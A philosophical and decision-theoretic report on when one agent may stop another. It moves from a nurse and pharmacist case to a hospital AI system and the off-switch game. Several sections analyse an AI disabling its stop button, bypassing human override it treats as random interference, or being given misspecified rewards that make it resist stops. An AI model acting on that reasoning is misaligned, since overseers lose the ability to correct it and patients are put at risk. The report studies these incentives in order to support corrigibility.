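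Alexander denies that blameless people are ever liable. He sees the visitor and the resident as two innocent people in a tragic conflict, and holds that a third party who knew all the facts would have no more reason to help one than the other unless something else favoured one of them. The neighbour may use force only if it is the lesser evil. Shooting one innocent man to save another doesn't meet that test, but tripping him clearly does.

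All these accounts therefore allow the neighbour to trip the resident. They disagree about shooting him. The same is true of the nurse, although the accounts line up a little differently:

- On Thomson's account, the nurse is about to violate the patient's right, so the pharmacist may intervene.
- On McMahan's account, the nurse is probably liable, because giving a drug with a known 1% risk is more like driving than like using a phone. The host who unknowingly serves poisoned sugar is more like the phone user.
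- On Quong's account, the nurse isn't liable. Giving a routine dose doesn't involve assuming that the patient lacks any rights. David Clark, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, thinks this makes the account too narrow, since mistakes about whether an act endangers anyone can also ground liability.
- On Alexander's account, the nurse isn't liable because the nurse isn't culpable.

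If the nurse isn't liable, the pharmacist can still justify intervening as the lesser evil. This justification requires the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm done, because the person harmed keeps their rights. Holding the nurse's wrist for a few seconds to prevent a severe reaction easily meets this condition, but breaking the nurse's arm might not.

### Whether the nurse may fight back

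If the nurse is liable, the nurse may not fight back, because a liable person has no right to defend themselves against the force to which they are liable. In Thomson's truck case, the driver cannot shoot you and then plead self-defence on the ground that you were about to shoot him. Thomson thinks the same is true of a blameless driver and of the man falling from the cliff. But she recognises that people who think the blameless driver and the falling man keep their right to life will probably also think they may fight back.

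*Justification Defenses and Just Convictions* (Schopp, 1993) explains how the criminal-law theorist George Fletcher reaches a similar conclusion without relying on liability. Fletcher holds that a justified act is right, not merely tolerable, so others may assist it and nobody may resist it. At most one side in a violent conflict can therefore be justified. Someone who acts on a reasonable mistake has only an excuse, meaning the act was wrong but the person is not to blame. Fletcher argues that treating such a mistake as a justification would have absurd results. If B were justified in striking C because B reasonably but wrongly believed that C was attacking, C would have to submit to an unprovoked beating.

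On this view the pharmacist has a justification, the nurse has an excuse, and the nurse may not resist.

Fletcher's critics think two justified people can come into conflict. Kent Greenawalt cites *People v. Young*, a New York case decided in 1962. Young saw what looked like a mugging and went to help the victim, but it was a lawful arrest. Greenawalt argues that Young deserves praise, since we want people to intervene when they have information like his. But the police were also justified in resisting him. Husak gives a case in which nobody is mistaken. Two passengers on the *Titanic* reach a lifeboat with one remaining place at the same moment and struggle for it. Perhaps no bystander should help either of them, but both are acting permissibly. Husak thinks "justified" need only mean "permissible", and rejects Fletcher's assumption that the law must always pick a side.

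Defenders of Fletcher can reply that justification depends on the facts. Young was wrong about what he saw, so he had an excuse and only the police were justified. This reply works well for conflicts that arise from mistakes, but not for the lifeboat case, or for a case McMahan discusses at length in which nobody is mistaken. A pilot fighting a just war is about to bomb a military facility, knowing that the explosion will also kill some civilians in a neutral country. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun. McMahan argues that the pilot is justified given all the facts, but that the civilians may shoot him down because he would otherwise wrong them, and that he may kill them first. He also argues that outsiders must stay neutral.

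The nurse and the pharmacist are more like Young and the police than like the pilot and the civilians. Both want the patient to get well, and they conflict only because one of them hasn't seen a test result. Tying justification to the facts therefore settles which of them is in the right.

However, it doesn't tell the nurse what to do. If the pharmacist had picked up another patient's result by mistake, the nurse would be in the right and the pharmacist would be the one with an excuse. The two situations may look the same to the nurse when the pharmacist shouts "stop". A rule that permits resistance only when the other person is wrong is of little use to someone who can't tell whether they are.

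*Why You're Not Entitled to Fight the Police* (Hsiao, 2026) offers a reason for restraint that the nurse could use. Hsiao, a philosopher and law enforcement officer, argues that someone under arrest should not fight back even if they believe the arrest is unjust, because the officer usually has information they lack. This presumption in the officer's favour gives way if the officer is clearly acting outside the law. The argument is open to question for arrests, since the person under arrest often knows better than the officer whether they did anything wrong. It fits the nurse better, because the pharmacist can read in the record everything the nurse knows about the patient's drug reactions.

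Even a nurse who may resist some force is not entitled to resist in every way. If the pharmacist's grip were about to break the nurse's wrist, the nurse might be entitled to pull free, much as the workman might resist the diverted trolley. But the nurse would be entitled only to protect the wrist, not to go on and give the injection, because that would harm somebody else.

Even if the pharmacist blocked the injection only to annoy the nurse, that would give the nurse no reason to continue, because the drug would be just as dangerous. Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, argues that a justified act needs both a reason that supports it and reasonable grounds for relying on that reason. On this view, the spiteful pharmacist would have no justification, even if blocking the injection happened to save the patient. Thomson would still call the act permissible. In her example, a man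 gives his dying wife what he believes is poison but is actually the only cure, and Thomson says he may give it to her even though he is wicked.

Permission to intervene and a claim against resistance are therefore separate things, and some theories support only the permission.

| Account | May the pharmacist use force to stop the nurse? | Does the pharmacist have a claim that the nurse not resist? |
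|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Yes, because the nurse would violate the patient's right | Yes, if the force is necessary and proportionate |
| McMahan | Yes, if taking a known risk makes the nurse liable | Yes, if the nurse is liable |
| Quong | Only as the lesser evil | Not on grounds of liability |
| Alexander | Only as the lesser evil | Resisting would be unjustified in light of the facts, but blameless if the nurse didn't know them |
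| Fletcher | Yes, because the facts justify it | Yes, every justification includes one |
| Husak | Yes, if the law permits it | Not from the permission alone |

### What changes when the agent is software

These cases are difficult mostly because force injures people, frightens them or takes away their liberty. The hospital's system has no body to injure, and pressing a stop button doesn't physically restrain anyone.

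The difference affects how sure the pharmacist needs to be. Let *p* be the chance of a severe reaction on the pharmacist's evidence. Releasing the dose is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 500*p*, or 10 − 510*p*. Pressing a button that does no harm is worth 0, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above 10/510, or about 2%. If stopping the nurse would mean breaking the nurse's wrist, a harm of 100, then stopping is worth −100 and is better only if *p* is above 110/510, or about 22%. The true threshold is higher, because the calculation ignores the nurse's rights, and a lesser-evil justification needs more than a slight net benefit. The pharmacist may therefore be justified in pausing a program on evidence too weak to justify hurting a nurse.

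Stopping software can still harm other people. Suppose the pharmacist could stop this dose only by shutting down the whole system, which would cancel 200 other routine doses. At an average net benefit of 4.9 each, the loss would be 980, almost twice the harm of the reaction. Stopping a program that is controlling a ventilator could kill someone. Necessity and proportion therefore still apply, but mainly to protect patients. A hospital can make them easier to satisfy by giving pharmacists a button that stops one dose at a time.

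Whether any AI system has interests of its own is disputed. If this one has none, the debate about liability doesn't apply to it, because, like a boulder, it has no right against force to lose. But if the system can't have obligations either, it can't have a duty to the pharmacist not to resist. Any such duty would fall on the developer and the hospital, which decide whether the system can override a stop.

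If the system has interests, the pharmacist has to take them into account. A short pause, after which the system resumes where it left off, still seems a small harm compared with a severe drug reaction. Permanently deleting the system could harm it much more, but the pharmacist can stop a dose without deleting anything.

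## What an unexplained stop tells the agent

If the pharmacist presses stop without giving a reason, the stop is still evidence about the patient, so the 1% risk in the record no longer justifies releasing the dose. How much the system should raise its estimate of the risk depends on how often the pharmacist is wrong.

### Why a probable false alarm still matters

Suppose the pharmacist stops 90% of the doses that would cause a severe reaction and 10% of the doses that would not. Among 1,000 patients with records like this one, about 10 would have a severe reaction, and the pharmacist stops 9 of their doses. The pharmacist also stops 99 doses for the 990 patients who would be fine. Of the 108 stops, 9 prevent a severe reaction.

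Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(reaction | stop) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.3%

Eleven stops in twelve are therefore false alarms. The system could correctly conclude that the pharmacist is probably mistaken about this patient, but it should still withhold the dose. Releasing it now has an expected value of (11/12 × 10) − (1/12 × 500), or about −32.5, while withholding it has a value of 0. If the system released the dose because the stop was probably a mistake, it would be choosing the option most likely to turn out best. By the same rule, Jill would risk John's life to cure a rash.

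The stop doesn't have to be very reliable to have this effect. The odds of a reaction were 1 to 99 before the stop and are 1 to 11 after it, a ninefold increase. The break-even risk is still about 2%, or odds of 1 to 50, so a stop that only doubled the odds would have been just enough. The absence of a stop is also informative, as long as the pharmacist has looked at the case. Of the 892 doses the pharmacist lets through, only one causes a reaction, a risk of about 0.1%.

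These figures are correct only if the 10% error rate holds for patients whose records contain no warning. If the pharmacist mostly catches dangers that are already in the record, using the overall error rate will overstate how much a stop adds when the record is clean.

The stop also changes what the system owes the patient. Because its evidence now favours withholding the dose, overriding the stop would wrong the patient on both Zimmerman's view and Bruno's, even in the eleven cases out of twelve where no reaction follows. Objectivists would say that the system ought to release the dose in those eleven cases, but that it would deserve blame for taking the risk if it did so after the stop. On every view, the stop removes the good excuse that ignorance had given the system.

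### How a better-informed adviser can be right

Suppose that the pharmacist, instead of pressing a button, tells the system, "You ought to withhold that dose." This is difficult for perspectivists to explain, because the statement seems false on the evidence the system had up to that moment. They face the same difficulty when the adviser who knows that drug C is the cure tells Jill to give it. Philosophers call this the problem of advice.

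For an objectivist such as Graham, Jack's statement is true, and was true before he spoke. This is an advantage of objectivism, but it depends on Jack knowing which option is best. *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (Björnsson and Finlay 2010) discusses an adviser who knows more than the agent but not everything. In its version of the miners' case, the agent believes that leaving both shafts open is the safe choice, which will save nine of the ten miners. The adviser has evidence that trying to block shaft A will fail but still save nine, wherever the miners are, and that leaving both shafts open will save all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B.

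| Option | Expected number saved, on the agent's evidence | Expected number saved, on the adviser's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 5 | 9 |
| Block shaft B | 5 | 5 |
| Leave both open | 9 | 5 |

The adviser should say, "You ought to block shaft A." Yet the adviser knows that one of the other two options would save all ten, so an objectivist has to call this good advice false. Likewise, an objectivist has to say that the pharmacist's statement, "That dose ought not to go out," is false in eleven stops out of twelve, even though it is sensible to say. Objectivists therefore also need to explain how advice can be good without being true.

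Zimmerman first answered, on behalf of perspectivists, that Jack says something false but is morally justified in saying it because of the good it will do. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, replies that Jack's advice doesn't seem like a justified lie. Jill would take it as the correct answer to her question.

Björnsson and Finlay hold that "ought" always refers to some body of information, which the context determines. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane object that the agent and the adviser would then be making claims about different information, so they wouldn't actually disagree. Björnsson and Finlay answer that people who deliberate usually mean something like "given the fullest information I can get before I have to decide". If they meant "given what I know at this moment", they would have no reason to look for more information. If a physicist arrives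 with proof that the miners are in shaft A, the agent's earlier conclusion turns out to be false, but it was still reasonable, because nobody could have expected her.

If the physicist had kept quiet, the agent's conclusion would have been true. She makes it false by speaking, so it is unclear how she is helping. Björnsson and Finlay respond that the agent mainly wanted to save the miners, and that having a true belief about what he ought to do was secondary. This seems right, and it also applies to a hospital, where the purpose of a stop is to protect the patient, whether or not it corrects an error in the system's earlier reasoning.

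Kiesewetter's own solution is to distinguish reasons for acting at once from reasons for acting later. If you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, you already have a reason on Tuesday not to leave town for the week. A fact is a reason for acting at once only if it is part of your evidence now. It is a reason for acting later only if it would be part of your evidence when the time came, provided you did everything you had decisive reason to do in the meantime. Jill is asking for advice about a future act. By the time she gives John a drug, Jack will have told her that C is the cure, so he can truly say that she ought to give C, and this answers the same question she asked.

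Zimmerman later gives a similar answer. He takes Jill to be asking what she would be obliged to do if both she and Jack did what they ought to do in the meantime. Kiesewetter tests this with a case called Jackass, in which Jack knows which drug is the cure but refuses to say. If Jack had done what he ought, he would have told her, and she would have been obliged to give B or C. So on Zimmerman's reading, Jill can work out that giving A is definitely wrong. But a conscientious doctor whose colleague won't help would give A. Kiesewetter therefore counts only what Jill herself ought to do in the meantime.

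This solution also has a drawback, because it makes the truth of advice depend partly on whether the adviser shares what they know. A bystander who knows that C is the cure, and intends to keep it secret, could truthfully tell Jill that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter accepts this in the earlier paper on perspectivism, but explains that the remark would still mislead, since listeners assume that such advice rests on the best information available. In the hospital case, the solution correctly places the fault with the pharmacist. If the pharmacist reads the test result and goes to lunch without telling anyone, the pharmacist has failed the patient, and the system ought to release the dose.

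The agent can't exploit this by refusing to listen, because the evidence that matters is what it would have if it looked as it should. It also shouldn't be too confident before anyone speaks. If Jill knows that other people in the room can tell which drug is the cure, she should say she doesn't yet know what she ought to do.

### Treating another person's opinion as one's own

The Bayesian calculation relied on a measured error rate. A more general question is what it means to treat someone as an authority, whether or not anyone has counted their mistakes. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the example of a weather forecaster. If, on learning that her probability of rain is 60%, you would make yours 60% too, and you would do the same for every other number and every other claim about the weather, then you treat her as an *expert* about the weather. The term comes, slightly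 altered, from Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (2016), which first appeared in 1986. In symbols, where P is your probability function, P′ is one that the adviser might have, and H is any claim in her field:

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Someone who defers in this way trusts both the adviser's information and her judgment, meaning how she draws conclusions from that information. Either can fail. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data and misread it. A sober one may lack a fact that you have. Elga imagines that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, while the forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. You shouldn't adopt her figure, but you shouldn't ignore it either. You should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a *guru*:

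P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X), where X is your extra information

Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad. A hospital system likewise shouldn't be built to believe whatever a pharmacist might say.

Matching an adviser's opinions exactly can be impossible, even when she is excellent. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, consider experts who are not certain that they are the expert. Suppose the best-informed person in the hospital is only 70% sure that she is the best informed. If you learn that her opinions are the expert's, you should be certain of it. But copying all her opinions would make you only 70% sure. You can't do both, so the rule of exact copying, known as Reflection, rules out deferring to anyone with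 this kind of self-doubt.

A popular repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too permissive. Suppose one of two claims is true, and the supposed expert gives the true one a probability of only 20%, whichever it is. Learning that she is the expert would reveal which claim is true, so the rule lets you defer to her. But you would lose every bet you let her place for you.

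They propose to define deference through decisions instead. You defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you expect to do at least as well by letting her probabilities settle it as by choosing with your own. They call this principle Value, and they prove that it is equivalent to a rule about beliefs called Total Trust:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

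Here E(X | …) is your estimate of X once you learn the fact after the bar. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least some number, yours should be at least that number too, and the same holds for "at most". Dorst and colleagues also prove that you meet this condition exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, where a wide range of measures count as reasonable.

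Total Trust suits an unexplained stop particularly well because the pharmacist doesn't report a probability. If the pharmacist weighs benefits and harms as the system does, and chooses sensibly, pressing stop shows only that the pharmacist estimates the value of releasing the dose to be below zero. A system that trusts that estimate must then estimate the value to be zero or less. The −32.5 from Bayes' rule meets this condition, but the system didn't need an exact figure to conclude that it should withhold the dose.

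In a choice between two options, someone who trusts the pharmacist's estimates also has a simple reason to let the pharmacist decide. If, on average, the doses the pharmacist stops are not worth releasing and the doses the pharmacist allows are, then following the pharmacist does at least as well as releasing every dose or withholding every dose. This kind of trust can be limited to one subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that most real deference is limited in this way. For example, people defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Likewise, the hospital system might trust the pharmacist about drug reactions and nothing else.

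### Why a reason can make it sensible to disagree

Even if you would rather let an expert decide than decide without hearing from her, you aren't committed to following her opinion once you hear it. An example from Dorst and colleagues, with payoffs invented for this report, shows the difference. A drug works for half of all patients. For half of the patients, a specialist knows for certain whether it will work. For the others, she puts the chance at 60%, though it is really 50%. Using the drug is worth +9 if it works and −11 if it doesn't.

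If you had to decide alone, you would never use the drug, because an even chance of success isn't good enough. The specialist would use it both when certain it will work and when putting the chance at 60%. This yields a gain of 175 over 100 patients, so you would rather let the specialist decide. But if you heard the specialist's exact probability each time, you could use the drug only when the specialist was certain, and gain 225. You would then be right to reject the specialist's recommendation for half of the patients.

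If the specialist says only "use it", you can't tell the certain cases from the doubtful ones. The drug works for two-thirds of the patients who get that recommendation, which is enough to make it worth using, so you should follow the recommendation every time. An agent that trusts its adviser may therefore have better grounds for disagreeing with a detailed report than with an instruction given without reasons. People often assume the opposite, that an instruction without reasons is easier to disregard.

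In the hospital, an explanation would help the system tell the 9 correct stops from the 99 false alarms. If the pharmacist said, "The test came back positive", the risk would probably rise well above 8.3%. If the pharmacist said, "I thought this was the patient in the next bed", it would fall back to about 1%. The system therefore has good reason to ask for an explanation, and should withhold the dose while it waits for an answer. It can't treat the lack of an explanation as a sign that the pharmacist has no reason, unless the pharmacist normally gives reasons and had time to do so.

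Kiesewetter allows that an adviser's bare statement of what the agent ought to do can be sufficient evidence for doing it, depending on whether the agent has good reason to trust the adviser. If Jill has good reason to distrust Jack, she ought to give A, whatever he says, because acting on his word would be too risky. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give C, because she would accept his advice if she were thinking properly. A hospital system that ignored stops because of a software fault would be like Jill in the second case, since it would have the evidence but fail to use it.

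An unexplained stop is most useful when the agent has something safe to do instead. If Jack told Jill only "Don't give A", she would know that something was wrong with A but not whether B or C would kill John, so she should give him nothing until she learned more. The hospital system has an easier choice, because it can tell from "stop" both what to avoid and what to do safely instead. If withholding the drug were also dangerous, the same instruction would be much harder to act on.

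### When the system already had the pharmacist's evidence

So far the pharmacist has had information that the system lacked. Suppose instead that the pharmacist has read only the record, which the system has also read. The system then learns nothing new about the patient's body from the stop, but it may learn that one of them has misread the record.

Suppose the system misses a warning in 1% of records, and the risk of a severe reaction is 50% when it has missed one and 1% otherwise. Before the stop, the overall risk is about 1.5%, and releasing the dose is worth about 2.4. If the pharmacist stops 90% of doses where the system missed a warning and 10% of the rest, a stop raises the chance of a missed warning from 1% to 8.3%. The overall risk rises to about 5.1%, and releasing the dose is now worth about −16. In Elga's terms, the system is now relying on the pharmacist's judgment. But the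 system can recheck the record, which it couldn't do with a hidden test result. If a careful second reading, by a method that doesn't share the original fault, finds no warning, most of the reason for worry disappears.

Philosophers disagree about how far you should shift your view towards that of someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at assessing it. Elga defends the "equal weight view", on which you should give that person's conclusion as much weight as your own. Critics reply that this would leave people without convictions on any disputed subject, and that a careful thinker in a group of a hundred such people should give their own assessment more than a hundredth of the weight. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concedes that a rule of always moving towards the other person's view becomes incoherent when the dispute is about the rule itself, and exempts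 such disputes.

Elga's argument against giving your own view extra weight is especially relevant to machines. Suppose you and an equally good adviser often disagree, and each time you conclude that the adviser probably made the mistake. After enough disagreements, the adviser's apparent errors would seem to show that you are the better judge, even though you had never checked who was right. Elga calls this absurd. A hospital system could do the same thing by recording a false alarm whenever a stop conflicted with its own estimate, until the pharmacist's apparent error rate was high enough for the system to ignore stops altogether. The hospital therefore has to measure the error rate independently of the system's estimates. This takes some work, because nobody sees how a patient would have reacted to a dose they never received, but the hospital could follow up a sample of stopped doses with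 allergy tests.

Agreement between overseers can mislead in a similar way. If a second pharmacist presses stop after reading the same test result, and would interpret it as the first did, the second stop adds almost no evidence. But if the second pharmacist has the same 10% error rate and makes mistakes independently, the second stop raises the risk of a reaction from about 8% (odds of 1:11) to 45% (odds of 9:11).

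In the extreme case, the system has read everything the pharmacist has read, has checked its own reading, and knows exactly why the pharmacist pressed stop. Perhaps the pharmacist stops every dose for patients over 80, and the 1% estimate already accounts for age. The pharmacist would then stop a dose for such a patient whether it was dangerous or harmless, so by Bayes' rule the risk stays at 1%, and releasing the dose is still worth 4.9. If the system should give way even here, the reason must be the pharmacist's job rather than anything the pharmacist knows.

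## The value-of-information argument for letting the overseer decide

A pharmacist who stops a dose has usually seen something that the record doesn't show, and the system can expect this in advance. It can release the dose at once, disabling the stop button if necessary, or announce the dose and give the pharmacist a chance to stop it. According to an argument from decision theory, the system should prefer to wait for the patient's sake, even if it has no special respect for pharmacists.

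### Why free information is worth having

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells his example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. You could estimate Eclipse's chances using only the fact that the champion jockey will ride, or using everything you know about the race. On the theory of probability Ayer was criticising, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is hard to see why you should base your bet on the second.

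In a three-page note in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good considered someone who has to choose an act and can first make an observation at no cost. He proved that observing and then choosing has at least as high an expected value as choosing now. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in the 1920s without publishing it, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow turn the theorem into advice: "look before you leap if looking is free."

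In symbols, let *e* stand for a possible result of the observation and *A* for an available act. EU is expected utility, which is calculated in the same way as Parfit's expected goodness. Then:

Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*A* | *e*) ≥ max EU(*A*)

The sum runs over all possible results, and "max" picks the act with the highest expected utility. The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

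The proof takes only a few lines. Let *B* be the act that looks best now. Its expected utility is the average of what it would be after each possible result:

EU(*B*) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(*B* | *e*)

Whatever the result, the agent can still choose *B*, so the best act after that result is at least as good as *B*:

max EU(*A* | *e*) ≥ EU(*B* | *e*)

Multiplying both sides by P(*e*) and adding up over all the results gives Good's theorem.

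Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income could impose one tax regime on the whole United States or give each state the regime that works best there. The second scheme can't do worse overall, because it does at least as well in every state. Similarly, an agent that looks first can fit its choice to each result.

Looking before acting is strictly better unless one act would be best whatever the result. A test that predicts a patient's reaction to a dose is useful because one of its results would change whether the system should release the dose. Finding out the patient's blood group has no value if it makes no difference to that decision.

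The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- Learning is free. It costs no money, time or opportunities, and it doesn't change the thing the agent is trying to find out. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks one last time whether it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
- The agent maximises expected utility.
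- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization, meaning that it will adopt the probabilities Bayes' rule gives, and that it will then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. He may be better off not looking.

Agents that don't meet the last two assumptions can have reason to avoid even free information. The theorem also holds only in expectation. A free tip about a horse may be wrong, and you may lose money you would otherwise have kept.

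### The off-switch game

In Good's theorem, the agent gathers information and then decides for itself, whereas in the off-switch game it can let somebody else decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game to study when a machine would have reason to leave its own off switch working. Stuart Russell, a co-author, uses the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to sum up the usual reason for a machine to resist being switched off.

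The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure how much utility a particular action would give her. Call that amount *U*. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act without letting the human intervene, for instance by disabling the switch.
2. It can tell the human what it would like to do and wait for her response.
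3. It can switch itself off.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if the human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows *U*, the action's value to her. If she is rational, she lets the robot act when *U* is zero or more and switches it off when *U* is negative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the better of acting and switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. A robot that acts gets the bad outcomes along with the good ones, and a robot that switches itself off gets neither. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the robot keeps the good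 outcomes and gets 0 in place of the bad ones.

The advantage of waiting, written Δ, is the smaller of two amounts, where E means expected value:

Δ = min { E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The first amount is the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second is the expected harm it would risk by acting. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if there is some chance of a good outcome and some chance of a bad one.

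Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value. The human's choice reveals whether *U* is positive or negative, which is all the robot needs to know to choose between the action and doing nothing. If the robot could learn her choice and then decide for itself, it would choose the same thing, so deferring to her is as good as learning from her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that the two can differ in value when signals may mislead.

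With a perfect human, the result is in one way stronger than Good's, because waiting does at least as well as either acting or switching off, whatever *U* turns out to be. The robot therefore doesn't need accurate probabilities to see that waiting is the safe choice.

This argument works only if the human's choice depends on *U*. Suppose a loose wire in the hospital stopped one dose in ten at random. Leaving the wire alone would be worth 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4, while bypassing it would be worth 4.9, so the system would have good reason to bypass it. An agent that sees human intervention as the same kind of random obstruction has the same reason to bypass people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a loss to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees intervention as interference with no corrective value.

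### A hotel booking and a drug dose

Russell illustrates the theorem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with an example that Neth also works through. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance she will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance she will refuse, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once.

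The dose case works in the same way if the pharmacist never makes a mistake and waiting costs nothing:

- Releasing the dose at once is worth (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 500) = 4.9.
- Announcing the dose and waiting is worth (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × 0) = 9.9.

The gain from waiting is 5, which equals the expected harm from the reactions the pharmacist prevents. Among 1,000 patients with records like this one, 990 benefit from the drug under either policy. The other ten have a severe reaction if the system doesn't wait, and go without the drug if it does.

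Waiting does have a downside in a hospital, but the calculation shows how much delay is acceptable. If delay lowered the value for every patient by 3, waiting would be worth 6.9, still more than the 4.9 from releasing the dose at once. If it lowered the value by 6, waiting would be worth only 3.9, and the system should release the dose at once.

The option of waiting also changes what the system ought to do before anyone presses stop. If the system can only release or withhold the dose, its evidence supports releasing it. But if it can also wait for the pharmacist without any downside, its evidence supports waiting, and releasing the dose at once is wrong in the evidence-relative sense. On Zimmerman's view, a system that disabled the button would therefore wrong all 1,000 patients, including the 990 who came to no harm.

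### Why the gain shrinks as confidence grows

The argument still works if the machine is very confident that its action is good, but the gain from waiting is smaller. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth between −10 and 90, which makes the assistant 90% sure that its user will like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the gain falls from 8 to 0.5.

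The same thing happens in the dose case as the risk changes:

| Chance of a severe reaction | Release at once | Withhold | Wait for a perfect pharmacist | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.95 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 9.49 | 0 | 9.99 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 5 |
| 2% | −0.2 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 10% | −41 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | −245 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gain is largest near the break-even risk of about 2%, where releasing and withholding are almost equally good. It falls as the system becomes more confident that one option is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they modeled the robot's belief about *U* as a normal distribution. The gain increased with the distribution's spread and decreased as its mean moved away from zero.

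The gain from deferring reaches zero only when the system is certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that first learns about a human's preferences from data. If the human is rational, deferring is the best choice as long as the robot remains uncertain. A system certain that the dose was safe would gain nothing from consulting even a perfect pharmacist, and if it thought the pharmacist might make a mistake, it would do better not to wait.

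Certainty is rarely justified in medicine, so a well-designed system should almost always expect some benefit from waiting. But a small benefit is easily outweighed. At a risk of 0.01%, the gain is only 0.05. A delay that left each patient 0.1 worse off would cancel it, and so would a pharmacist who stopped 1% of the safe doses.

The hospital could try to strengthen the system's incentive to wait by making it less confident than it should be. If the system believed that the risk was 5% instead of 1%, its expected gain from waiting would rise from 5 to 9.5. But on a night when no pharmacist was available, it would withhold every routine dose, losing an average of 4.9 each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a similar trade-off and found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Exaggerated doubt reduced that value more when the robot had more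 actions to choose from.

### Accepting a stop for the sake of the goal

This argument does not require the system to value obedience. The system's goal is to benefit the patient, and if the pharmacist never errs, a stop means that the dose would have injured the patient. *The Veto Variable* describes being switched off as evidence that continuing was bad "by the agent's own lights". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes building AI systems in general on this basis. The machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, which it would be uncertain about at first and would learn about from how people behave.

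In the off-switch game, an uncertain robot strictly prefers to wait for the human's decision, and it has no reason to switch itself off or to trick the human into doing so. A hospital system that provoked the pharmacist into stopping a safe dose, for example, would lose the patient's benefit of 10. A different approach is to make a machine indifferent to its off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues achieved this way was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

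However, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the argument works only if the system is already trying to optimise a human's utility, which is a difficult open problem. Suppose the hospital had accidentally trained its system to maximise the number of doses it releases. Releasing a dose at once would score 1, while waiting would score 0.99 on average, because the pharmacist stops one dose in a hundred. The system would have a reason to disable the button, however good the pharmacist was. Making it less certain about drug reactions wouldn't help, because reactions wouldn't affect its score.

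Designers could instead reward a machine directly for shutting down on request, but a large enough reward would give it a reason to get people to press the shutdown button, which is one of the incentives Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. The off-switch game avoids this because the machine benefits only from stops that people have good reason to make.

### Preferences about a hotel and facts about a patient

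In the hotel example, the assistant is uncertain about what its user wants, whereas in the hospital everyone agrees on what each outcome is worth, but the system doesn't know how this patient's body will respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly might choose something disastrous if it lacked a key fact that she knew. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise treats the game as a model of any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. The mathematics is the same for the hotel and the hospital, because in both the machine doesn't know whether *U* is positive and the human does.

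Unlike the hotel guest, who decides about her own stay, the pharmacist decides for someone else. The theorem applies here only if the pharmacist stops exactly those doses that would be bad for the patient, which requires the right motives as well as information. Suppose the hospital blames pharmacists for severe reactions but never for withholding treatment. A pharmacist who knew all the facts might then stop some safe doses to avoid blame. The system might have no good reason to let such a pharmacist decide, even if it could trust the pharmacist's knowledge.

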